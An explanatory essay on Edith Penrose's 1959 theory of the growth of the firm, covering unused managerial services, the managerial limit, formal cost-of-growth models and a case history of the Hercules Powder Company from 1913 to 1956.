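# Unused Managerial Resources and the Growth of Firms: Edith Penrose's Theory

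## What Penrose asked, and the terms she used

In *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959), the economist Edith Penrose (1914–1996) set out to explain why companies expand, in which directions, and how fast. Her central claim is that much of the impulse to grow comes from inside the company. A company never gets all the use it could out of the people, machines and materials it pays for, and enterprising managers look for something to do with the rest. Managers matter most in her argument, because planning any expansion takes some of their time, and a company can expand only as fast as that time allows.

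Economists mostly overlooked the book, but management scholars took it up. Langlois (2024), in *Edith Penrose*, puts its citations at more than 46,000, the vast majority of them in management and strategy. Her name is most familiar in those fields from the resource-based view, a school of strategy research that explains firms' performance and scope by the resources they hold. The school goes back to a 1984 article by Birger Wernerfelt. Langlois doubts that it took up much of what was new in her work. Its researchers study how a firm can profit from resources that rivals find hard to copy, whereas Penrose asked how firms come to have such resources and what they do next with the ones they have.

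### How the book came about

Edith Tilton grew up in California, the daughter of a road engineer, and came to economics largely by chance at Berkeley, where she graduated in 1936. Widowed at 23, she went to Geneva to work at the International Labour Office with Ernest Penrose, a British economist who had taught her and whom she later married. She spent much of the war in London on the staff of the American ambassador, then worked at the United Nations, where she helped Eleanor Roosevelt with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In 1947 her husband took a chair at Johns Hopkins University, and she enrolled there as a graduate student. She finished her doctorate, on international patents, in 1951 under Fritz Machlup, an Austrian émigré who cared a good deal about how economists defined their terms.

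Machlup and G. H. Evans, the head of the economics department, had a grant from the Merrill Foundation to study how firms grow. Most of the project was empirical, and Penrose took on the theory. "I had no special interest in firms," she said in an interview reprinted in Pitelis (2009), *Edith Penrose's 'The Theory of the Growth of the Firm' Fifty Years*. She needed to earn money and the subject seemed interesting. After nine months of reading and thinking, she concluded that the theory of the firm she had learned as a student was not relevant to growth.

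In the summer of 1954, Penrose spent six weeks at the Hercules Powder Company, an American maker of explosives and chemicals, with free access to its staff. She also studied the case histories of other companies. She finished a long study of Hercules in 1956, but dropped it from the book to save space and published it separately. In that study, *The Growth of the Firm*, Penrose (1960) says that she designed the case to illustrate her argument and that the histories of other firms shaped her reading of it. The case can therefore show that her mechanism is possible and what it looks like in detail, but evidence of how common it is has to come from the statistical studies that other people did later.

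By the time the book appeared, Penrose was on her way to the University of London, where she turned to studying oil companies and developing countries. She wrote little more about the growth of firms until the last years of her life, when management scholars started inviting her to write about it.

### The best size of a firm

The theory that Penrose set aside does have something to say about size. It describes a firm that makes a given product and has to decide how much of it to make. Suppose the cost of each unit, when the firm makes q units, is

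average cost = F/q + c + dq

Here F is the fixed cost of the plant, c is the cost of material and labour for each unit, and dq is the part of the cost per unit that rises with volume, as the plant gets crowded and the managers have more to keep track of. Average cost falls at first because more units share F, then rises because the increase in dq outweighs that saving. It is lowest at q = √(F/d), which is 100 units if F is 10,000 and d is 1. A firm that makes 100 units pays 200 a unit on top of c, while a firm that makes 50 or 200 pays 250. Under competition, firms end up making 100 units, which economists called the optimum size. In this model, a firm that makes 50 units has reason to grow to 100 but no further.

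Economists had once described firms more fully. Alfred Marshall, the leading British economist of the late nineteenth century, compared an industry to a forest and its firms to the trees, each with its own age and character. For analysis he used a "representative firm", one with a fairly long life, fair success and normal ability, but he did not suppose that all real firms were like it. In 1928 his successor Arthur Pigou replaced it with an "equilibrium firm", which has no internal features and is defined entirely by market prices. Pattit, Pattit and Spender (2024), in *Edith T. Penrose*, think the version Penrose met in her nine months of reading was probably Pigou's.

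In a 1984 lecture, Penrose said that the firm described by the cost curve had no "insides". The lecture, quoted at some length in *Edith Penrose’s influence on economic analysis, strategic management and political economy* (Michie and Oughton, 2024), contains her clearest statement of her question. She wanted to know whether something "inherent in the very nature of any firm" limits how fast it can grow. The cost curve can't answer this, because it shows the size at which a firm will stop growing but not whether the firm takes two years or twenty to get there.

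Penrose had no quarrel with the older theory as a theory of prices and quantities, she wrote, "so long as it cultivates its own garden and we cultivate ours." But she denied that a real firm has a best size, because a cost curve belongs to a product. A firm that has reached the bottom of the curve for dynamite can start making something else. It can't start making everything else at once, because its experienced managers have only so much time. In Penrose's account, this limits how much a firm can grow in any given period, but not how large it can eventually become.

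Penrose's denial rests on a claim about administration, which is the part a critic should challenge. On the older theory, costs eventually rise whatever the firm makes, because no group of managers can run an organization of unlimited size. If that is right, the rising part of the cost curve returns, this time for the whole firm. Penrose thought that firms could adapt their administrative structure to larger and larger scales if they had enough time. She also questioned the usual evidence that size overwhelms managers. The logic of her theory does not settle the matter, which depends on what large organizations can actually do.

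### Resources, services and what managers can see

Penrose held that "the firm" has no single correct definition and that one chooses a definition to suit the question. For her own question, she defined a firm as "both an administrative organization and a pool of productive resources". The first half of this definition distinguishes the firm from the market. People inside a firm work to plans that its managers draw up, while dealings between firms take place through buying and selling, so the firm extends as far as its managers' instructions carry. The second half covers what the managers have to work with, which is plant, stocks of material, land, the workers and the managers themselves.

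Penrose distinguished a resource from the services it can yield. If an explosives company employs a chemist to test its powder, the chemist is the resource and testing powder is one service. The same chemist could develop lacquers without further training, since nitrocellulose, one of the main raw materials of explosives, is also an ingredient of lacquer. By hiring one person, the firm has acquired at least two services, but it uses only one. Penrose held that, strictly speaking, the inputs to production are the services of resources, never the resources themselves. Kor and Mahoney (2004) conclude that a firm creates value by using its resources well and inventively, not merely by having them.

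The services also change over time. A firm buys physical resources with known uses, but the people who handle them discover other uses and learn from the work. After five years, our chemist knows things about this company's nitrocellulose that no newly hired chemist knows.

*Unused services* are services that a firm's existing resources could provide but currently don't. Penrose thought every firm always has them. Some are simply idle time, as when testing takes the chemist three days a week and leaves the other two free. But even if testing fills the whole week, the chemist's ability to develop lacquers is an unused service by Penrose's definition. A busy firm can therefore have many unused services, and it may profit from hiring someone cheaper to do the testing so that the chemist can develop lacquers.

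A firm's *productive opportunity* is the set of activities that its managers see and can take up. Two explosives companies might employ equally good chemists, but only one might have a manager who has dealt with paint makers and knows what they complain about. Lacquer is then part of that company's productive opportunity but not the other's. Penrose treated the business environment as an "image" in the manager's mind, made up of what the manager believes customers want and rivals can do. The firm's own resources help shape this image, so they influence which openings the firm investigates as well as which it can exploit.

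Penrose used *enterprise* to mean the readiness to search for new profitable uses of what a firm has, and to try them. She counted it as a productive service, like those of labour and machines, so in her terms a timid management is short of an input. This makes the theory harder to test. When a firm with plenty of unused services doesn't grow, a defender of Penrose can always say that it lacked enterprise. The theory will fit any outcome unless we can recognize enterprise before the firm expands or fails to.

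The last term is the *managerial limit*, the cap that experienced managers' time puts on how much a firm can expand in a given period. Economists also call it the Penrose effect, and for some decades it was almost the only idea they took from her. The limit exists because new managers, however able, have to get to know the firm and their colleagues before they can plan its expansion, and the existing managers have to teach them.

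### Economies of size and economies of growth

If a firm has no best size, why would growing ever be profitable? The older answer is economies of size, meaning that larger firms produce more cheaply because they are larger. A big acid plant makes acid at a lower cost per ton than a small one, whoever owns it, and will still do so next year. Penrose accepted that such economies exist but added another kind, economies of growth, the advantages a particular firm has in taking a particular next step because of services it already has on hand.

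An explosives company that already pays for two spare days a week of a chemist's time can begin work on lacquers for little more than the cost of materials, while a newcomer without a chemist has to hire one for the whole week. This advantage comes from the chemist's spare time, not the company's size, so a small company may have it when a giant does not. It ends once lacquers have grown into a business with its own chemists. After that, the company makes them no more cheaply than an independent lacquer maker of the same scale would.

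It follows that a firm can gain from each step of its growth without gaining anything from being large. Breaking up a firm is the natural test. Costs rise if the firm's advantage came from its size, but Penrose expected that efficiency would often not suffer if the firm had grown through economies of growth. She pointed to Hercules, which US courts had separated from the chemical company DuPont in an antitrust case and which kept growing for the next forty-odd years. The example illustrates her point fairly well but is weak proof, since nobody can observe what DuPont would have done with the same plants had it kept them.

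Penrose assumed that firms seek long-run profit, and economies of growth give such a firm a reason to expand even if nobody in it cares how big it is.

### Some neighbouring terms, and where the disagreement lies

*Diversification* is a firm's entry into products or markets that are new to it. Penrose considered it the ordinary form of expansion, which needed no special explanation, because she defined firms by their resources. In her view, a firm's current products are one of several ways it could use those resources. She remarked that many firms of her day made few or none of the products that had established their reputations.

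The term *slack* comes from *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) by Richard Cyert and James March, and means resources beyond what an organization needs for its present work. Slack and unused services overlap but are not the same. If a chemist has two free days, that time is both slack and an unused service. If the chemist tests powder all week but could be developing lacquers, the ability to develop lacquers is an unused service, but there is no slack. Finding little slack in a firm therefore does not show that it has few unused services.

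*Transaction costs* are the costs of finding a partner in a market, agreeing terms and enforcing them. The idea goes back to Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that firms exist because directing people is sometimes cheaper than repeatedly contracting with them. Penrose distinguished firms from markets in much the same way, though she did not take the distinction from Coase. As Pitelis observes in *Globalization, Development, and History in the Work of Edith Penrose* (2011), she largely accepted that firms exist and did not examine why they do when markets could do the job instead.

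The chemist's spare time does not by itself explain why the firm grows. The explosives company could use the two spare days to go into lacquers, or it could hire the chemist out to a lacquer maker for those days and collect a fee without growing at all. Penrose argues that unused services push an enterprising firm to expand. Economists who start from transaction costs reply that spare resources lead to expansion only where the market for them fails, so that the firm cannot sell or rent them out on decent terms. Others look to the managers, who may like running a large firm, or may prefer a quiet life and leave the chemist idle.

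## Penrose's argument: how unused services lead a firm to grow

Penrose sets out the core of her theory in two chapters of the 1959 book, the first on the managerial limit on growth and the second on unused services. The argument is easier to follow in reverse order, starting with why firms expand and then turning to what limits their expansion.

### Why a firm never gets full use of its resources

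Take an invented soap maker with three kinds of resource. A boiling pan makes 60 tonnes of soap a week, a packing line packs 100 tonnes and a warehouse handles 150. Nobody sells two-thirds of a packing line, so the firm has to acquire whole units of each. If it acquires just enough units for its output, it has this much idle capacity, in tonnes a week:

| Output | Idle in pans | Idle in packing lines | Idle in warehouses |
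|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 40 | 90 |
| 100 | 20 | 0 | 50 |
| 150 | 30 | 50 | 0 |
| 200 | 40 | 0 | 100 |
| 240 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 300 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The idle capacity disappears only at 300 tonnes, the lowest number that 60, 100 and 150 all divide. At any smaller output, the firm pays for something it doesn't use. If it makes 200 tonnes and raises output to 240 to fill its pans, it needs a third packing line, which leaves 60 tonnes of packing capacity idle. Penrose compared the managers' task to a jigsaw puzzle in which some "awkward corners" nearly always stick out.

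A real firm has far more than three kinds of resource, and the output at which they would all be fully used is usually far more than it could sell. If the soap maker added a stamping machine that handles 70 tonnes a week, that output would rise from 300 tonnes a week to 2,100.

Indivisibility has a weakness as an explanation of continued growth, though, because the firm always has less than one whole unit of each resource idle, however large it gets. At 200 tonnes, a third of the soap maker's warehouse space is empty. At 1,000 tonnes, it has seven warehouses and 50 tonnes of empty space, which is under 5%. If the units stayed the same size, a large firm would gain little, relative to its size, from filling them.

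Penrose's account of specialization partly answers this. A small soap maker has one office manager who buys the tallow, keeps the accounts and writes to customers. A larger one can employ a full-time tallow buyer, who knows the market and gets better prices. But this buyer could probably buy for a firm three times the size, so the firm now has a bigger indivisible unit. The buyer may also be a good bookkeeper, and that ability goes unused. Penrose described a "virtuous circle" in which specialization raises the output needed to use the firm's resources fully, and a firm that grows towards that output can employ still more specialized people and machines, which come in even bigger indivisible units.

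Experience also creates unused services, as with the explosives company's chemist, and these would remain at any level of output. After two winters, the soap maker's warehouse foreman knows that the building stays dry enough to store paper, which nobody knew when the firm took the lease. Penrose distinguished knowledge that people can pass on, for instance in writing, from experience, which changes the person who has it. "But experience itself can never be transmitted," she wrote in a passage that Kor and Mahoney quote. A rival that read a report on the warehouse would still lack the foreman's judgement of what else the building might be good for.

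Even if a manager finds a plan that fully uses every machine and skill, the staff will learn by carrying it out, and the firm will have unused services again. This is why Penrose thought that a firm never settles at a point where it has no internal reason to expand.

Unused services give a firm a reason to expand, but not always a good enough one. A few idle hours on a packing line may not be worth anybody's attention, and a firm could have thousands of unused services without a profitable use for any of them. Penrose ruled this out by separately assuming that an economy always has profitable openings somewhere for a firm willing to look beyond its current products. That is plausible for a growing economy and a firm with versatile people, but much less so for a colliery with a worked-out seam and a lot of spare winding gear.

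### Why managers cannot be hired ready-made

Penrose argues that a managerial limit keeps firms from growing very fast, even if every firm has unused services and the economy has openings for them.

Suppose the soap maker wants to start making candles. Someone has to choose the candles, find the wax, pick the staff and make sure that candle orders don't hold up the soap. An outsider from the candle trade may know far more about wax, but doesn't know which foreman to trust with a new process, or which soap customer will leave if a delivery is a day late. Penrose described a management group as "something more than a collection of individuals", because its members have experience working together. A firm can hire individuals, but they become part of the group only by working with the people already there.

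A firm's existing managers can plan only as much expansion as they have time for after running the current business. New managers learn the firm by working on its plans alongside them, so the size of those plans also limits how many new managers the firm can usefully take on in the following period. Penrose called the result a "fundamental and inescapable limit" on how much a firm can expand at any one time.

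A firm might stop growing sooner because it runs out of money or customers, or because its managers decide that the risk is too high. Penrose argued that each of these limits depends largely on management. Investors will usually back competent managers with a sound idea, so a firm that is short of capital often lacks people who can inspire confidence. Managers who can't sell more soap can look for something else to sell. They can also reduce uncertainty by gathering information, but that takes their time too. These arguments suit an established company better than a new one. The founder of a two-person workshop may have plenty of time and ideas and still be unable to borrow, and it seems forced to blame this on a lack of managerial services.

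Buying another company can ease the limit but not remove it. The buyer gets a team whose members already know each other, which Penrose considered a more important reason for acquisitions than removing a competitor. But the parent company's managers still have to find the target, negotiate the price and work out how the two organizations will deal with each other. She expected firms that grow by acquisition to grow in jumps, with plateaus in between while managers absorb what they have bought.

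Managers can also exceed the limit. A firm may hire faster than its people can get to know one another and the business, but Penrose expected its efficiency to suffer. Her limit is best understood as the point at which further expansion starts to damage the firm.

### How managers' time comes free again

The firm always faces this limit, but the limit recedes. Launching candles takes a lot of planning. Once the staff know the process and the customers order regularly, someone can supervise candles in an hour or two a day, and the managers who planned the launch are free for other work. By then the newcomers have become experienced managers, and everyone knows more about how to add a product. Penrose called her chapter on this "The Receding Managerial Limit".

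*Knowledge Creation in the Learning Firm* describes a similar cycle. A firm's new resources add to its knowledge, which prompts a search for markets. Once the firm has won those markets, some of its resources become free and the search begins again. According to the paper, Penrose's case study fitted the industrial districts of Emilia-Romagna and Baden-Württemberg in the 1980s and described what London's factories lacked at the time. This is one observer's impression, but it suggests that firms can fail to start the cycle.

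An invented example shows what the cycle needs to continue. A team of managers has 100 working days in each period. Running the firm takes 0.8 days per unit of size, and adding a unit takes 2 days for planning and for training new staff. The firm starts at size 100.

| Period | Size at start | Days to run the firm | Days left over | Units added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | 110 | 88 | 12 | 6 |
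| 3 | 116 | 92.8 | 7.2 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 119.6 | 95.7 | 4.3 | 2.2 |

At the end of the first period, the managers get back the 20 days they spent on planning. But the ten new units take 8 days a period to run, so only 12 days remain for the next expansion. Each addition is 60% of the one before, so the firm grows by less and less as it approaches 125 units, the size at which running it takes all 100 days. This limit is the "best size" of the older theory, and it reappears because the example, like that theory, gives the management team a fixed capacity.

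Suppose the managers learn from the first expansion, so that running the firm takes 0.7 of a day per unit instead of 0.8. At size 110, running the firm takes 77 days and leaves 23, enough to add 11.5 units, which is more than the first expansion added. If the managers learn nothing after that, growth slows again and stops near size 143, a higher limit than without the improvement.

A firm can grow indefinitely only if its management team's capacity keeps pace with its size. Suppose running each unit again takes 0.8 of a day per period, but each new unit, once settled, has also added one day of experienced managers' time per period. At size 110, the team has 110 days and needs 88 to run the firm. The other 22 days are enough to add 11 units. The firm grows by 10% every period and has no final size. If each new unit added exactly 0.8 of a day, the firm would grow by 10 units every period, and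 with less it would eventually stop growing.

So to keep growing, a firm needs new activities that bring more managerial time than they take to run, or it has to find ways to run its existing activities with less managerial time. Managers' idle time at the outset gets the firm through only the first few steps. Idle machines make no difference here, because the firm would add the same 10, 6 and 3.6 units whether it had one spare packing line or fifty. On Penrose's account, the renewal of its managers' capacity keeps a firm growing. She wrote that the interaction between managers and the firm's other resources "encourages continuous growth, but limits the rate of growth".

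The example's most obvious simplification is that every added unit takes 2 days of managers' time. Penrose thought that the time needed for each dollar of expansion depends on the kind and method of expansion, how close it is to what the firm already does, and market conditions. A second soap plant that copies the first might take half a day per unit, and a move into cosmetics might take five days. This variation makes the limit harder to test, because a firm that grows quickly and then slowly might be following the pattern in the first table, or it might have moved from easy expansions to difficult ones. Later researchers have used data on thousands of firms and plants to try to tell whether the limit binds in practice.

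### Why unused services look cheap

Economies of growth can favour a firm with spare resources over a newcomer. The soap maker described earlier, at 200 tonnes a week, has 100 tonnes of warehouse space empty. In this example, whose numbers are also invented, a warehouse costs 3,000 a week, and candles sell for 220 a tonne and cost 200 a tonne to make and deliver, before storage. A new firm that wants to sell 100 tonnes of candles a week has to rent a whole warehouse, which adds 30 a tonne, so it loses 10 on every tonne. The soap maker pays for its warehouses whether or not it fills them, so it makes 20 a tonne on the same sales, or 2,000 a week.

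The advantage covers only the first 100 tonnes. If the soap maker wants to sell 200 tonnes of candles, it will have to rent another warehouse for the second 100, which will leave it with 50 tonnes of empty space to fill.

Services that the firm already pays for are not necessarily free to use. The soap maker might want the empty space next year for more soap. If it could rent the space out, the cost of candles includes the rent it gives up. Managers' time is usually the scarcest service that an expansion uses. If planning the candle business takes 20 days and earns 2,000 a week, and the same 20 days would have produced a soap-flake business that earns 5,000, then choosing candles was a mistake, even though they cover their costs.

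In another passage that Kor and Mahoney quote, Penrose says that a new activity counts as a success only if it proves to be "a better use of resources of the firm than any alternative use". An accounting profit isn't enough. The activity must also remain the best use, and she expected managers to reappraise their activities continually. Unused services make some expansions appear to cost little, but managers can tell whether an expansion was worthwhile only by comparing it with the other things they could have done.

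### Why they steer the direction of growth

The same cost advantage also helps determine the direction in which a firm expands. The soap maker's empty warehouse gives it a reason to make candles but not to move into hairdressing. If its tallow buyer had time to spare, it would have a reason to make other tallow products, and a chemist who understands fats would lead it to different products. According to Kor and Mahoney, in Penrose's theory the shortage of top managerial and technical talent sets the rate of growth, while the firm's knowledge and underused resources set the direction.

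More specialized services tend to have a stronger influence on a firm's growth. Penrose thought that firms try hardest to make full use of their most valuable specialized services, which are harder for other firms to get than, say, warehouse space. A firm may buy a good deal of ordinary equipment just to make full use of its chemists. She argued that many of the largest companies had expanded from strong technical competence in a specialized area of manufacturing, and that this gave them the strongest and most lasting position a firm can have.

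Apart from their effect on costs, unused services influence what managers look for, because a firm's resources help shape its managers' image of the market. Penrose held that unused services shape the search for knowledge. She called them "a challenge to innovate, an incentive to expand, and a source of competitive advantage", though she said this of the enterprising firm. Managers may not notice unused services at all. *Penrose's "unused services"*, which examines her theory from a cross-cultural perspective, concentrates on how managers come to notice them. It treats growth as a matter of how a management team makes sense of its resources and learns to "see" the services they could yield.

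Penrose accepted that rising demand for a firm's products strongly influences its growth, and in her 1960 article on Hercules she says that demand may well dominate in the short run. Over longer periods, she thought it arbitrary to separate the influence of demand from that of resources, because a firm's resources affect which demand its managers notice and try to develop. For example, the soap maker did not face a "demand for candles" until someone there began to think about candles.

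This reply is reasonable, but if resources and demand can't be separated over the long run, then we can't use a firm's long history to work out how much each contributed. Penrose's claim about the direction of growth is easier to check. If she is right, firms should enter new fields that use their existing resources more often than they would by chance, and an outsider who knows those resources should be able to guess roughly which fields.

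### A formula for the cost of growing quickly

Penrose's book contains no mathematical model. Economists supplied several later, mostly of the managerial limit. The simplest version says that the cost of growing rises faster than the growth itself:

C = K(g + bg²)

Here C is what the firm spends on expansion in a year, K is the value of its resources at the start of the year, and g is its growth rate, so g = 0.1 means 10%. The number b measures how much a faster pace strains the managers. If b is zero, the firm pays only for the new resources, which cost Kg. The term Kbg² is the extra cost of growing quickly, which comes from mistakes, confusion and experienced people training newcomers instead of running the business.

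A firm with K = 100 million and b = 5 pays 6.25 million to grow by 5%, which adds 5 million of new resources at 1.25 per unit. Growing by 10% costs 15 million, or 1.5 per unit, and growing by 20% costs 40 million, or 2 per unit. The firm therefore saves money by growing more slowly. Expanding by 21 million in a single year would cost about 43 million, while reaching the same size through two years of 10% growth would cost 31.5 million.

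Suppose that each 1 million of new resources, once in place and working, is worth 2 million to the firm. Then 5% growth leaves it 3.75 million better off, and 10% growth leaves it 5 million better off. At 20% it gains nothing, because the extra cost of growing quickly cancels the whole benefit. The best rate is 10%. In general, if v is the worth of each 1 of new resources, the best rate is g = (v − 1)/2b. K does not appear in this formula, so a firm ten times as large should also grow by 10%. The formula gives a best rate of growth but no best size, which matches Penrose's aim of shifting the question from the size of firms to their growth.

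The Japanese economist Hirofumi Uzawa introduced a more general cost function of this kind in 1969 and named it after Penrose. In earlier models of investment, expanding quickly cost nothing extra, so a firm that was too small would grow to its best size at once and afterwards only replace what wore out. Real firms don't behave like that. With Uzawa's function, firms in the same industry grow at a common steady rate and invest a constant proportion of their assets.

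The formula covers only half of Penrose's argument. It leaves out unused services and takes the reason to expand as given, through the value v. The term b also doesn't have to reflect limits on management. The equation would be the same if fast growth cost more because builders charge overtime or suppliers run short of steel, so evidence that fast growth is expensive doesn't by itself support Penrose's explanation. *Penrose's The Theory of the Growth of the Firm*, a 2016 article on the book's origins and its reception by scholars, quotes a doubt that she would have recognized her own work in a model like Uzawa's.

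Other models restored managers to the theory. Paul Rubin's 1973 model treats the firm as a collection of resources and has it balance using existing resources against developing new ones. In Martin Slater's 1980 model, managers divide their time between keeping up production and training the managers whom future production will need. An earlier model had concluded that profit-maximizing and growth-maximizing firms would choose much the same output and prices. Slater showed that this conclusion depended on assuming that the growth rate does not affect production costs. Once growth takes managers away from production, the two kinds of firm can behave quite differently.

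The 2016 article adds a small model in which managers divide their time between supporting current production, training new managers and developing new business. If they develop too little new business, the firm misses opportunities. If they develop too much, the firm has more output in the next period than its managers have time to support. Fast growth in one period therefore slows growth in the next, as in the example of the team with 100 days. Managers who plan for this can train enough new managers to make up for the slowdown, but the training takes up some of the time they have now.

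## One firm's history: the Hercules Powder Company, 1913–1956

The antitrust case that split the Hercules Powder Company from DuPont began in 1907 and ended in a ruling against DuPont. According to *Boom Times*, a Distillations photo essay drawn from the Hercules archives, DuPont then agreed in a settlement to divide its explosives business between itself and two new firms, Atlas and Hercules. Hercules opened in January 1913 and made only explosives.

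In her 1960 case study, Penrose puts the new firm at 1,000 employees and nine plants. (A 1962 company pamphlet quoted in Miller (2021) also gives 1,000 employees but counts eleven sites.) By 1956, Hercules had 11,365 employees, 22 plants in the United States and total assets of nearly $170 million, which made it the country's 165th largest industrial company. Its fixed assets, mainly plants and equipment, had grown fairly steadily, by a little over 5% a year. Hercules paid for almost all of this growth out of its own profits, and it bought only eight companies, all of them small. Penrose could therefore study growth from within without having to separate out the effects of big mergers or new money from investors.

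### After the First World War

Hercules grew because of the First World War, and its staff learned some chemistry that they didn't need for making explosives. Britain wanted acetone, a solvent used in making cordite, and according to *Hercules Inc*, an encyclopedia entry on the company, the contract barred Hercules from using any known source. Hercules sent ships into the Pacific to harvest giant kelp and made acetone from it. Penrose thought this gave the firm experience in a kind of organic chemistry that mattered a good deal later.

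When the war ended, orders for explosives collapsed, and Hercules had more plant, staff and money than the explosives business could use. In 1919 it set up a research department to look for other products it could make at a profit.

Hercules already had one candidate in nitrocellulose, cotton treated with nitric acid. In 1915 it had bought a plant that made nitrocellulose from linters, the fuzz left on cotton seeds, mostly for smokeless powder. Lacquer makers needed a soluble version. Hercules developed one and was established in the field by 1923, with the car industry as its biggest customer. Its nitrocellulose output rose from 100,000 pounds in 1918 to 28 million pounds in 1944, about 24% a year, and the price fell from 75 cents a pound to 33. Experience with explosives helped, because Hercules knew how to control a dangerous material in its own plants and in its customers'. Some companies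 that had made their own nitrocellulose found it cheaper to buy from Hercules.

The lacquer business fits Penrose's account of the direction in which firms grow, but its dates fit less well with her account of why they grow. Hercules was experimenting with nitrocellulose for other industries by 1917, while still busy with war orders, because it felt sure of a large market. The post-war surplus can't have started that search, although it may well have sped it up. Penrose could reply that the ability to make lacquer materials was an unused service even while the plants were full. That is a fair reply, but it means idle plant and staff explain less of this episode than they first seem to.

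### Pine stumps

Hercules did not expect cellulose to keep all of its remaining wartime staff busy, so the research department proposed a second field, naval stores, the old name for rosin, turpentine and pine oil. Rosin usually came from the gum of standing pines, but Hercules planned to extract it from the stumps that loggers left behind. Its chemists could purify the rosin, and it could blast the stumps out of the ground with its own dynamite. Loggers had cut so many pines during the war that many people expected gum to stay expensive for years. In 1920 Hercules built a plant in Mississippi and bought another company, which had a run-down plant and a large supply of stumps.

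Then the pines grew back, gum prices fell, and rosin from stumps couldn't compete. The business lost money for many years, and Hercules nearly gave it up. But the company kept funding research, and its chemists found ways to turn rosin into hard resins for paint and varnish, an industry Hercules already supplied. Work on the other products of the stump led to insecticides. By 1928 naval stores had its own department, and Penrose ranks it with cellulose chemistry as one of the two main foundations of the company's later growth.

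It is less clear that naval stores made money. *Hercules Inc* says that in 1935 the division was the company's second largest investment but brought in the smallest share of its sales, and that it did not become profitable until the mid-1970s. The entry is not very reliable (it wrongly says that nitroglycerine turns cotton into nitrocellulose), and whether the division was profitable depends on whether one credits it with the profits on resins and insecticides. But if the entry is even roughly right, Penrose counted a business that earned little or nothing for half a century as a success. Her own test for a new activity was whether the firm had any better use for the same resources, and naval stores may well have failed it. Spare chemists and cheap dynamite lowered the cost of entering the business but did not affect the price of gum.

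### "What do you see in CMC?"

During the Second World War, Hercules needed a substitute for a lubricant it could no longer get, and began making a cellulose gum called sodium carboxymethylcellulose, or CMC. The staff were impressed by the gum but weren't sure what American industry could do with it, so the company described it in trade paper advertisements that asked "What do you see in CMC?" Food companies wanted it as a stabilizer, for instance in ice cream, and so did makers of lotions, drugs and cosmetics. Oil companies put it in drilling mud, a use Hercules had not expected. Penrose called this "an almost perfect example" of a firm creating demand because it wanted a use for what it had.

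One of these advertisements, *What Do You See In CMC* (1946), survives in the company's archive. It describes the gum's properties, such as solubility and tackiness, and its back cover describes uses in many industries. Hercules therefore knew of a fair number of uses by 1946, so Penrose's remark that "no one knew" is slightly overstated. Her main point holds, since Hercules had the product before it had most of the customers.

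Penrose reports that Hercules looked for these uses as a matter of policy, regularly reviewing its resources and asking "What have we got to offer?" Most of its salesmen had technical training, and the company expected them to learn their customers' production problems and bring back ideas for new products. She also says that the managers cared more about workmanship and product development than about "expansion for its own sake" or quick profits. If she is right about them, Hercules grew elevenfold in 43 years without much desire to be large, though it did want profits and paid people to look for new uses for its resources.

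### Casein and a flour mill

Hercules bought the Paper Makers Chemical Corporation in 1931, mainly to gain an outlet for its rosin, which paper mills use. The purchase also brought it a business in casein, a milk product used in making paper. Casein made money until government price supports raised the cost of American milk and imported casein became much cheaper. Hercules stopped making it in 1953, after what Penrose calls many years of unsatisfactory performance. The company still had an organization and a sales staff that it wanted to use, and these unused services gave it a reason to keep spending in the field. It tried to develop a chemical to replace casein in paper, and was still trying when Penrose wrote.

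Idle staff mattered most in Hercules's purchase of the Huron Milling Company in 1956. Hercules had a plant in Virginia that turned linters into chemical cotton, the raw material for its cellulose products. The supply of linters depends on the size of the cotton crop, and in the years before 1956 there weren't enough to keep the Virginia staff fully employed, so Hercules looked for other work for them. Huron, a family firm in Michigan, made food supplements and flavourings from wheat flour, including monosodium glutamate (MSG), and its owners wanted to retire. Hercules also hoped to learn about the chemistry of amino acids. It paid for Huron in shares and put it under the Virginia department.

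The idle staff came first, then the search, and then the expansion, which is the order Penrose's argument requires. But the staff's skills were not specific to flour milling. Hercules bought that business partly because a family happened to be selling it.

Penrose finished her study in the year Hercules bought the mill and wrote that the results of the purchase remained to be seen. The Historical Marker Database's *History of Industry in Harbor Beach*, which transcribes a marker in the town where the mill stood, gives some of them. Hercules began building a fermentation plant for MSG in 1961, stopped making MSG in 1965 and leased the plant to another company. In the early 1970s, some fifteen years after Hercules bought the flour mill to give its cellulose staff work, the site began to produce CMC, a cellulose product, for detergents. Hercules sold part of the site in 1975 and had sold the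 rest by 1990.

### Managers with time to spare

Towards the end of the study, Penrose says it is probable that the services of the firm's administrative and technical staff "have rarely been fully used", and that from a purely managerial point of view Hercules could have expanded much faster than it did. This fits poorly with her theory, because if the managerial limit had been holding Hercules back, its managers should have been short of time. They apparently had time to spare for most of four decades, while the company grew at 5% a year, faster than industry as a whole but slower than some firms in related fields.

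When Penrose asked people at Hercules what held it back, they disagreed. Many, especially the junior executives, blamed its insistence on paying for growth out of profits and keeping plenty of cash, which they felt had limited their own opportunities. A senior executive of long standing thought the company was short of profitable openings. He said it would borrow or raise money from its shareholders if it had more good openings than it could afford, and he thought it had enough able people, since the war had shown that it could do far more than it was doing. Another senior executive said, "Give us the men, and we will do the job."

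Penrose did not accept the financial explanation as it stood, because a firm that raises little outside money may simply not need it. Nor did she accept that openings were scarce in any absolute sense. She thought Hercules' officials lacked confidence in fields they did not know well, and she traced this to the kind of enterprise the company had. It was adventurous with products, sometimes making small quantities of one before any market was evident, and it would spend heavily on speculative research. But it would not build plants in a new field until it had done its own research there.

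Hercules's late entry into petrochemicals shows the effect. After the Second World War, a cheap plastic called polystyrene began to replace cellulose acetate, which Hercules made, in moulded goods. Many polystyrene producers had learned petrochemistry during the war, while Hercules was working on other things. Hercules stayed out and started making moulding powders from its own cellulose acetate. It entered petrochemicals seriously only much later, largely with processes it had developed itself. Penrose remarks that a less cautious firm might have entered much earlier by buying other companies.

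Penrose concluded that the knowledge and experience of the existing staff were the basic constraint on the company's growth. Finishing a project freed managers' time, but that time was of little use unless they also knew the next field. A cellulose chemist, for example, couldn't use spare time to plan a polystyrene plant. The managerial limit therefore depended on knowledge as well as time, which explains how it could restrict growth even when some managers were idle.

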